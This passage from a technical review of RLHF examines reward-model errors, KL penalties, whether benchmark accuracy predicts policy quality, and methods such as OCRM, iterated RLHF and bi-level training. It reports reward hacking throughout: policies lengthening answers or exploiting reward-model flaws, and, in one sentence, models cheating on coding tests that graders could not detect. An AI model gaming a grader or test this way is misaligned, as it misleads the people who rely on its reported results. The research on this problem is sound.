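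If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference must have almost the same true reward. The learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward barely changes. No β prevents this, because for every β the sum $Z$ in the closed form is infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward are much less harmful. In that case, $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. The resulting policy earns the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, but it moves farther from the reference. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward the policy earns grows without limit as β approaches zero.

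This result requires the reward model's errors to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exactly right except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. In that range, its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a wide spread, so very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses. As selection gets stronger, the true reward of the selected responses approaches 1 but can't exceed it. Kwa and colleagues say it approaches 0, but with normal errors, responses near the top of the range are still more likely to get very high scores.

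Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

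They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model. The policy would gain less than 0.03 points. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million responses would result in the same KL divergence.

These tests suggest that the catastrophe is unlikely for those two models. But they measured the tails of the scores, and the tails of the errors could in principle be different. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Because a model with a limited input length accepts only finitely many texts, its scores always have a maximum, and the theorem can apply only approximately. Even with a heavy tail, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, but Kwa and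 colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the learned reward and the KL divergence.

Capping the reward model's scores removes the problem but can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares, where rare large gains and losses matter. With capped rewards, the program would have no more incentive to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

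If real reward models have light tails, heavy tails cannot explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward, so the responses a reward model most overrates tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### When a small change in reward moves the whole policy

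In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) examines how much the best policy changes when the reward function changes slightly. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, no action's optimal value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The policy can still change sharply, because when two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either of them the only best action. If a policy chooses evenly among $m$ tied actions, breaking the tie can shift $(m-1)/m$ of its probability to one action, which is half for two actions and 90 per cent for ten.

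Ties and near-ties are common in language because many wordings are equally good. Xu uses this to explain why a model may ignore a requested format. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, formatted and unformatted answers get the same score. Adding a small bonus for the format can then make the model switch abruptly to using it.

Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that favours the policy closest to the reference. In the closed form, two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. The penalty also reduces the effect of small differences in score. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and they score 1 and 1.001. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the second response, but at β = 0.1 it does so 50.25 per cent of the time.

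Xu proves a general limit for entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for being random, with weight $\alpha$. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The same argument applies to the KL penalty when each response is a single action. The reference policy only adds a fixed amount, $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to each score, so a change of $\delta$ in the scores can move at most $\delta/(2\beta)$ of the probability. At β = 0.25, a change of 0.01 can move at most 2 per cent. For a change of 0.5, the limit is 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee.

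The drawback of this stability is that the policy keeps giving responses that score below the best one. Xu notes that these may include subtly false answers that score nearly as high as true ones. Smoothness also doesn't correct large errors. Xu applies the theory to published cases of models that cheated on coding tests when the grader could not detect it. But when a grader scores cheating above honest work, the two aren't tied, so the wrong reward is enough to explain those cases.

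### The improvement that the penalty blocks

The penalty limits improvement even when the reward model is perfect. In the three-response example, a policy could gain 0.51 over the reference by always giving A. With the true rewards as scores, the best penalised policy achieves about a quarter of this gain at β = 2 and about three quarters at β = 0.5.

The penalty is most restrictive when the reference policy rarely gives the right response. If it refuses a harmless request 999 times in 1,000, the helpful answer needs to score 6.9β more than the refusal to appear half the time. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability whatever its score. The formula treats a rare good response the same as an equally rare bad response with the same score.

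No single β suits every reward model. In the example, with the scores (1, 0, 0.5), the true reward keeps rising as β falls. With (1, 0, 3), it peaks near β = 1.4, and with (0, 1, −1), it never exceeds the reference policy's 0.49. The learned reward rises as β falls in all three cases, so developers can't use it to find the best β. They need a separate measure of quality, such as new human judgements.

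### Whether training still uses it

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that the case for the KL penalty is strongest when the reward is learned, but argues for dropping the penalty when training a model to reason more efficiently. When a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right, the reward has fewer errors for the penalty to limit. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy.

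Papers on reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they use the KL penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) removed it by setting β to zero, citing earlier work that found better performance without it. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) and *iGRPO* (2026) kept it. Both build on GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls the penalty a key ingredient of such training. These papers are poor evidence of what large developers do when they train chat assistants on learned rewards.

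*APO* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty on a model that reads both images and text. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the version without the penalty learned faster and led for most of training, but its score later began to fall while the penalised version kept improving. The penalised version also did better on general benchmarks throughout. The paper attributes the decline to the policy forgetting earlier knowledge as it moved away from the reference. If so, the penalty can be useful even when the reward is accurate.

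The penalty in these systems may also differ from the one in the closed form. GRPO usually estimates the KL divergence separately for each token. If $u$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one, the estimate is

$$u-\log u-1$$

This estimate equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ when averaged over tokens drawn from the current policy. But in the form that *iGRPO* gives, its average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies swapped. *Multi-Task GRPO* multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, which restores the intended KL direction for each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that penalizing each token separately still misses how an early token affects the divergence later in the response.

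The swapped penalty protects less against rare, overrated responses. With the scores (1, 0, 3) and β = 2, the optimum under the intended penalty gives response C 3 per cent of the time and earns 0.57. The optimum under the swapped penalty gives response C 21 per cent of the time and earns 0.27, less than the reference policy's 0.49.

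## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

A more accurate reward model trains a better language model only up to a point. Very inaccurate reward models train poor language models, but among reasonably accurate reward models, a higher benchmark score only weakly predicts a better language model. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling more reliably than those of RLHF.

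Critics of ranking accuracy often conflate three claims: that accuracy has no bearing on the quality of the trained policy, that it is insufficient because equally accurate reward models can train very different policies, and that it would predict policy quality well if developers measured it on other data. Experiments contradict the first claim and support the second. Changing the test data helps in some experiments, but not reliably.

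### Is accuracy useless?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions, and kept versions from different stages of training, with accuracies from 44 to 77 per cent. They then used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes against these versions, stopping a run if the language model moved too far from the reference model.

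This is weak evidence. The paper gives no correlation coefficient and uses a single dataset. Three other reward models scored the policies, and their accuracy on the three tasks (69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 per cent) was hardly higher than that of the best reward models under test (69, 77 and 70 per cent), so a policy could lose points because of a scoring error. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but they did not test this. Even if their result is correct, it shows only that the most accurate reward model need not produce the best language model, and the least accurate ones did not produce it either.

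A more direct test needs a true reward for comparison. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and flipped a different share of the preference labels at random for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised the same Llama model against all ten, using best-of-N and PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible gain the substitute delivered:

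$$\frac{J_r(\pi_{\hat r})-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J_r(\pi_r)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $J_r$ is the average true reward, $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the policy optimised against the substitute, and $\pi_r$ is the policy optimised against the true reward. A value of 1 means the substitute worked as well as the true reward, and 0 means it brought no gain.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a Pearson correlation with this measure of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Under PPO, accuracy therefore accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in results. This made accuracy useful in this setting, although Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, and similarly accurate reward models could produce quite different results.

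The design may make accuracy look more informative than it usually is. Random label flips create reward models that vary widely in quality, but they do not add a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, that a policy could learn to exploit. The 90 pairs also come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

### The lineage effect

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted both best-of-N and RLHF results. For best-of-N, they drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model fine-tuned on examples but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. They used 113 reward models to select responses and scored the selections. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

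The correlation might be lower with a stronger language model. The researchers tried three stronger models but didn't use them, because so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less.

For RLHF, they trained the same language model with PPO separately against each of 17 reward models, using β = 0.05, and averaged its scores on nine benchmarks. The average before training was 54.1. They report the best checkpoint for each reward model, so the scores would not reflect a later collapse. The table groups the reward models by the language model they started from and the preference data they were trained on. Skywork and Tulu are two collections of preference data, and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection.

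| Starting model and training data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu; Tulu data, with or without Skywork's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu; Tulu data with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu; Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Tulu data, with or without Skywork's | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

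The models trained on flipped labels are further evidence that accuracy has some value. The worst of them scored far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing and cut the policy's average to 38.0. Among the nine reward models in the top row, however, a gap of 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference to the PPO result.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is 0.72, based on the paper's figures. Without the three models with flipped labels, it is −0.72. For best-of-N, leaving them out lowers the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.66. Experimenters are therefore likely to find that accuracy helps if they include some very bad reward models, but they may find the opposite if they compare only decent ones.

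The negative correlation comes mostly from the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-N results but barely improved the policy under PPO. Two reward models, one built on Tulu and one on Llama, were trained on the same data with the same learning rate and number of epochs. The Tulu-based model scored 67.9 on RewardBench 2 and raised the policy's score to 60.4, while the Llama-based model scored 72.9 but left the policy at 54.5. Another Llama-based reward model with the same settings gave 55.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

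Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model and the policy it trains should come from the same line of post-trained models. Sharing a base model is not enough, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both derive from the same one. Repeating the runs with a smaller β of 0.0325 did not close the gap. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

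The experiment has only one policy, so it cannot show whether the problem is a mismatch in lineage between the policy and the reward model or a general defect in the Llama-based reward models. Training a Llama policy against both kinds of reward model would distinguish these explanations. Malik and colleagues found that reward models are slightly biased towards text written by their own base model or its relatives, but they did not show that this bias causes the poor PPO results.

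Other benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores. This supports the claim that accuracy is insufficient and suggests that switching to another general benchmark would not be enough.

### Why best-of-N and RLHF can disagree

Best-of-N limits the damage from a reward model's errors. If the language model gives a response with probability $p$, the response appears among N samples with probability at most $Np$, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as common. In best-of-16, a harmful response that appears once in a million samples can make up at most 16 in a million of the selected responses, however high its score.

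RLHF has no such fixed limit. At the closed-form optimum with β = 0.05, the value used in the PPO experiment, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Real training runs stop well short of this, but they can move much further towards an overrated response than best-of-16 can.

The earlier example with three responses shows how the two methods can rank reward models differently. The reference policy generates responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1.

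| Scores for A, B, C | True reward with best-of-16 | True reward at the RLHF optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 (the true rewards) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1, 0, 3 | 0.70 | −0.97 |
| 0, 1, −1 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

With the scores (1, 0, 3), best-of-16 selects the bad response C whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 15 per cent of the time. The average true reward is still 0.70, but a model trained with RLHF on the same scores produces C almost every time. The reward model with scores (1, 0, 3) is therefore better than the one with (0, 1, −1) for best-of-16 and worse for RLHF.

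Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which responses it selects. In RLHF, that multiplication has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty coefficient β by ten. Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the scores, so it is a more suitable measure for best-of-N than for RLHF.

The methods also differ in which responses the reward model scores. In best-of-N, they all come from a fixed language model, whereas in RLHF the policy changes during training, so the reward model must score new kinds of responses.

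### Equal scores, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case against relying on accuracy alone. It compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write an assessment of two responses before choosing one. The two models were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
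| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The researchers then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same way. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of science and mathematics, coding, instruction following and general ability kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the reward model, but collapsed when RRM-32B was.

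Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward models reaching correct verdicts for bad reasons. In their example, a user is upset and the reward model prefers the comforting reply because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to add bullet points instead of comforting the user. The researchers used Gemini-3-Pro to check whether the assessment behind each correct verdict matched a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59.0 per cent of RRM-32B's assessments failed, compared with 40.0 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

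Across all the reward models used for RLHF in the study, accuracy on the three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the policy's average score. When a verdict counted as correct only if its explanation also matched, the correlations rose to 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96.

These coefficients come from only seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly influences them. For the other six, the paper's tables give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for plain accuracy and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still correlates more strongly, but its advantage is much smaller. Two of the seven models were also trained with the paper's own method, which rewards matching explanations. Gemini-3-Pro prepared the reference explanations and checked the matches, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy is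 insufficient, but weaker evidence that checking explanations solves the problem.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better score on the chat benchmark ArenaHard after RLHF. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length was much more stable, and the policy's ArenaHard score was the highest. They conclude that reward-model weaknesses of this kind affect RLHF more than the RewardBench score does.

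Accuracy would be sufficient if errors were independent noise. Suppose that true rewards and errors are both normally distributed, as in the earlier example of a planner choosing among noisy plans. The ranking accuracy $A$ on random pairs of responses then determines the share $s$ of an apparent gain that is real:

$$s=\cos^2(180^\circ\times A)$$

About a tenth of the gain is real when the reward model is 60 per cent accurate, half when it is 75 per cent accurate, and about nine tenths when it is 90 per cent accurate. Wen and colleagues plotted this relationship numerically and found clear outliers among their best-of-N results.

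Overoptimisation also differed among pairs with similar accuracy. When the true reward was the model trained without flipped labels, stronger selection barely lowered it, but when the true reward was a model trained with 15 per cent of its labels flipped, stronger selection lowered it noticeably with nearly all the substitutes. Independent normal noise cannot produce such a decline, so the errors must have had some other structure that accuracy does not measure.

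### Would other test data predict better?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked benchmark scores against users' votes. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them with nine popular reward models. For each reward model, they paired its highest-scoring response with another from the 16, and trained a copy of the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

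Four of the nine reward models, including the largest (340 billion parameters), did not improve the language model's rating. The best raised it from 1178 to 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of comparisons with the original.

The researchers built a new benchmark, PPE, and tested many ways of scoring reward models on it. Accuracy on its human preference data was the best predictor of the users' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst, perhaps because training exploits its weak spots. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models had almost no correlation with the ratings, and RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with them.

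Because PPE and RewardBench both measure accuracy, this contrast supports the claim that the choice of data matters. But with only nine reward models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures makes the correlation look stronger. The researchers had also chosen reward models with high RewardBench scores. This narrows the range of scores, which can turn a positive correlation negative, as happened in the RewardBench 2 experiment when the worst reward models were left out.

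PPE's success does not carry over to PPO either. Frick and colleagues warn that their results apply to the training method and language model they used. In their design, as in best-of-N, the reward model scores only responses from the original language model. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, PPE Preference accuracy has a correlation of −0.29 with the final result across the 14 reward models trained without flipped labels.

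Wen and colleagues replaced the original RewardBench test responses with responses from the language model that the reward model would train. This lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, a gain small enough to be noise.

The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. For PPO, the correlation was strongest when the better response in each pair ranked near the top and the worse one ranked in the middle. For best-of-N, it was strongest with pairs from the middle and bottom. This is consistent with PPO pushing the policy further towards high-scoring responses and so depending more on the reward model's accuracy on those responses.

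The correlation also depended on the prompts. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematical prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematical prompts, while the correlation for accuracy on any other category was at most 0.34. For PPO, the correlation for mathematical prompts was only 0.15. Rewriting the test prompts so that they differed from those used to evaluate the policy also weakened the correlation for PPO.

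Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation by about 0.02 for best-of-N and 0.03 for PPO. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons, and with the same annotation budget, the extra responses did not significantly improve the correlation for PPO. In these experiments, better test data made accuracy somewhat more predictive of RLHF results, but still not a dependable predictor.

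The data used to train the reward model may matter more than the data used to test it. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), GPT-4.1 labelled pairs of responses and later judged the finished policies. A reward model trained on the policy's own responses led to a win rate of 26.8 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent for one trained on better responses from Gemini-2.5-Pro. Training on both gave 30.7 per cent. However, the combined data brought no gain on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, so the researchers suspect that the policy had learned to fit GPT-4.1's judgements. The best reward model can therefore depend on how success is measured.

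*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for changing the test data. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models using GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the policies' results. Accuracy on their own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60 per cent, equivalent to a correlation above 0.77. Both comparisons used the same reward models and policies, so the difference comes from the benchmark. The reward models were built on various base models, which suggests that accuracy can still predict policy results despite differences in lineage.

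Reward models that score higher on a specialised benchmark do not necessarily lead to better language model performance. Reward model rankings on the personalised benchmark from Ma and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.26 with rankings in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with rankings after PPO. For two rival benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. All these coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were compared. With so few, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

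Another option is to keep the test data but weight each ranking mistake by the harm it would do during training, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) does. This measure usually correlates better than plain accuracy with results after RLHF, although the correlation can still be weak.

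## Does changing how rewards are learned remove the mismatch?

Changing how rewards are learned can reduce the mismatch, but no method tested so far has removed it. Developers can retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning, train it on information beyond annotators' verdicts, or do without it. Each change has produced better language models in some experiments. Most of these changes affect only the link between the reward model and the policy. They don't address whether the preference labels and final tests reflect what users want.

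### Reweighting old comparisons

OCRM, the method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the original language model and $\pi_i$ the current policy, the weight of a comparison is

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(\text{chosen})\,\pi_i(\text{rejected})}{\pi_1(\text{chosen})\,\pi_1(\text{rejected})}$$

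If the current policy is three times as likely as the original model to produce the chosen response and half as likely to produce the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. The label stays valid because an annotator's preference between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

OCRM works in stages. It first trains a reward model on the unweighted comparisons and runs PPO against it, for 100,000 samples in the language experiments. It then computes the weights for the new policy, retrains the reward model with them, resets PPO's value function and optimiser, and continues training the policy. In each stage, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the previous stage's final policy, where the retrained reward model should be most accurate.

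The paper demonstrates the idea on a task where an action is a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model has four hidden neurons, too few to fit the whole surface. It ranks points well near the starting policy, but its accuracy falls as the policy moves, and the policy's true reward rises and then drops. Retraining with weights after 200,000 samples shifts the network's limited capacity to the region the policy has reached. After three stages, the policy is close to the best one, while ordinary PPO stalls.

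The method needs more data when its weights are large. The paper's upper bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A largest weight of 100 would therefore require about 10,000 times as many comparisons as a largest weight of 1 to reach the same bound.

In the language experiments, a large "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons and evaluated the results. The table shows how often this model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation.

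| Task and language model | Before | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
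| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

OCRM did best in every row, although only the first row averages several seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

The reweighting may explain little of this gain. In the language experiments, the researchers kept the weights stable by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns a ratio of a million into a weight of 1.014 and a ratio of $10^{-40}$ into 0.91, so all the comparisons count almost equally. In a single-seed test on summaries, PPO with the original reward model won 59.6 per cent of the time. Moving the KL reference without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full OCRM method reached 71.7 per cent. The new reference therefore supplied 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped PPO but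 did not match OCRM.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy predicts the next word. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the module that reads these states and the layer that outputs the score. For labels, it uses the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest in each group.

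With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent. On a summarisation task, it raised the win rate from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval figure to 25.4 per cent. Retraining the output layer on the reward model's own labels, without hidden states, improved chat results but lowered the win rate on summaries to 66.9 per cent. Such labels reproduce the reward model's mistakes, and R2M has no outside source to correct those that the policy's hidden states don't reveal.

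### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can get that outside information by asking annotators about the current policy's responses. Both remedies have counterparts for dynamics models. Distribution correction reweights stored transitions, and DAgger collects new ones.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better one. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policy could move very far from its starting point. They used eight random seeds for nearly every variant.

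Overoptimisation decreased with each round but was still present after the fourth, and most variants gained little after the third. At KL divergences above about 200, the first round's policy fell to negative gold scores, while later policies' scores stayed positive when each round restarted from the original language model.

Newer labels and more labels both improved the policy. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons led to a better policy than the first reward model did, even though it had no more data. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, although training the reward model then takes more compute each round.

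Wolf and colleagues also varied the policy's starting point. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable choice, though it discards whatever the policy had learned. Continuing from the previous policy kept its faults, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

In the simulation, a gold model supplies both the labels and the final score. This tests whether a reward model stays accurate as the policy changes, but not how disagreement or drift among real annotators would affect later rounds. Larger models might also behave differently.

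### Combining several reward models

An older remedy is to train several reward models and use their average score, or the lowest one, so that a response must convince all of them. Averaging removes only the errors that the models do not share. If each model's errors have variance $\tau^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ models has error variance

$$\tau^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big)$$

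Averaging four reward models cuts the variance of the error by 75 per cent if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the cut is 37.5 per cent, and adding more models can never raise it above 50 per cent. A bias in the preference data, such as one towards long answers, is likely to appear in every model.

Scoring each response with several models also takes more compute. Weight averaging avoids this by merging the models' parameters into a single network. Wolf and colleagues tried both approaches with the reward models from successive rounds. Neither clearly beat using the latest reward model alone at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, the average score and the lowest score improved considerably and came close to the results from combining all the data. The earlier work had combined models trained on much more similar data, so this does not directly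 test the original designs.

### Checking a judge's reasons

Generative reward models explain their verdicts, but developers usually train them only to pick the response that annotators preferred. R-Align, the training method that Lai and colleagues propose, rewards such a judge only if its verdict is right and its reasons match a reference explanation:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verdict is right and the reasons match}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

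Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks whether the judge's reasons match the reference explanation. It first identifies the points in the explanation that determine which response is better, such as a calculation error in one response. It then checks whether the judge found those points, and rejects an assessment that mentions only formatting or style.

Lai and colleagues trained judges of two sizes, once with R-Align and once with a reward for the verdict alone, then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The table groups the eight tests they ran on each policy. Three are chat tests (WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge), and the others cover mathematics, science, coding and precise instruction following.

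| Judge | Average of three chat tests | Average of five other tests | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before RLHF) | 47.4 | 57.8 | 53.9 |
| 8B, no further training | 59.6 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 64.1 | 53.7 | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained with R-Align | 66.8 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 64.4 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 65.2 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
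| 14B, trained with R-Align | 69.5 | 57.0 | 61.7 |

At both judge sizes, policies trained with R-Align judges scored about 2 points higher on the overall average than policies whose judges were trained on verdicts. All of the policies' gain over their starting point came from the chat tests. With the 14B R-Align judge, the policy did slightly worse on each of the other five tests than it had before RLHF. With the 8B R-Align judge, the policy's score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, fell from 32.0 to 26.9. Part of the mismatch between rising reward and the developers' other goals therefore remained.

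The reference explanations also limit the method. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of them after seeing the correct label. Because a comparison can have several good explanations, a judge might lose its reward for giving a valid one that the reference lacks. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains generative reward models with critiques written by people, which reduces dependence on another language model's explanations. It compares the reward models by training policies that differ only in their reward model.

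### Training the reward model through the policy

Bi-level methods treat reward learning and policy training as one nested problem, much as Optimal Model Design does for dynamics models. The outer problem chooses a reward model that predicts preferences well on responses from the policy that is best under that same reward model:

$$\min_{\hat r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_{\hat r}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\text{chosen})-\hat r(\text{rejected})\big)\Big]$$

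Changing the reward model affects this loss by changing both the scores and which responses the policy gives. A method that simply alternates between updating the reward model and the policy leaves out the effect on the responses. Calculating that effect exactly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid second derivatives by tracking two policies. One maximises the learned reward, and the other also tries to lower the outer loss. The difference between them indicates how the reward model should change. Under several assumptions, they prove that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer help. At the proven rate, reducing the bound on the squared gradient tenfold takes about $10^{10}$ times as many steps. Keeping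 a fixed bonus for randomness in the policy's objective lowers this to about 1,000 times as many, but the algorithm then solves a slightly different problem.

Zeng and colleagues tested the bi-level method by training a small language model to write cheerful tweets, with a rule-based sentiment score in place of human preferences. The bi-level method did substantially better than standard RLHF, but it had an advantage because it received labels for new responses throughout, while standard RLHF trained its reward model only once. The alternating method is a fairer comparison because it also received new labels, and it still did worse than the bi-level method.

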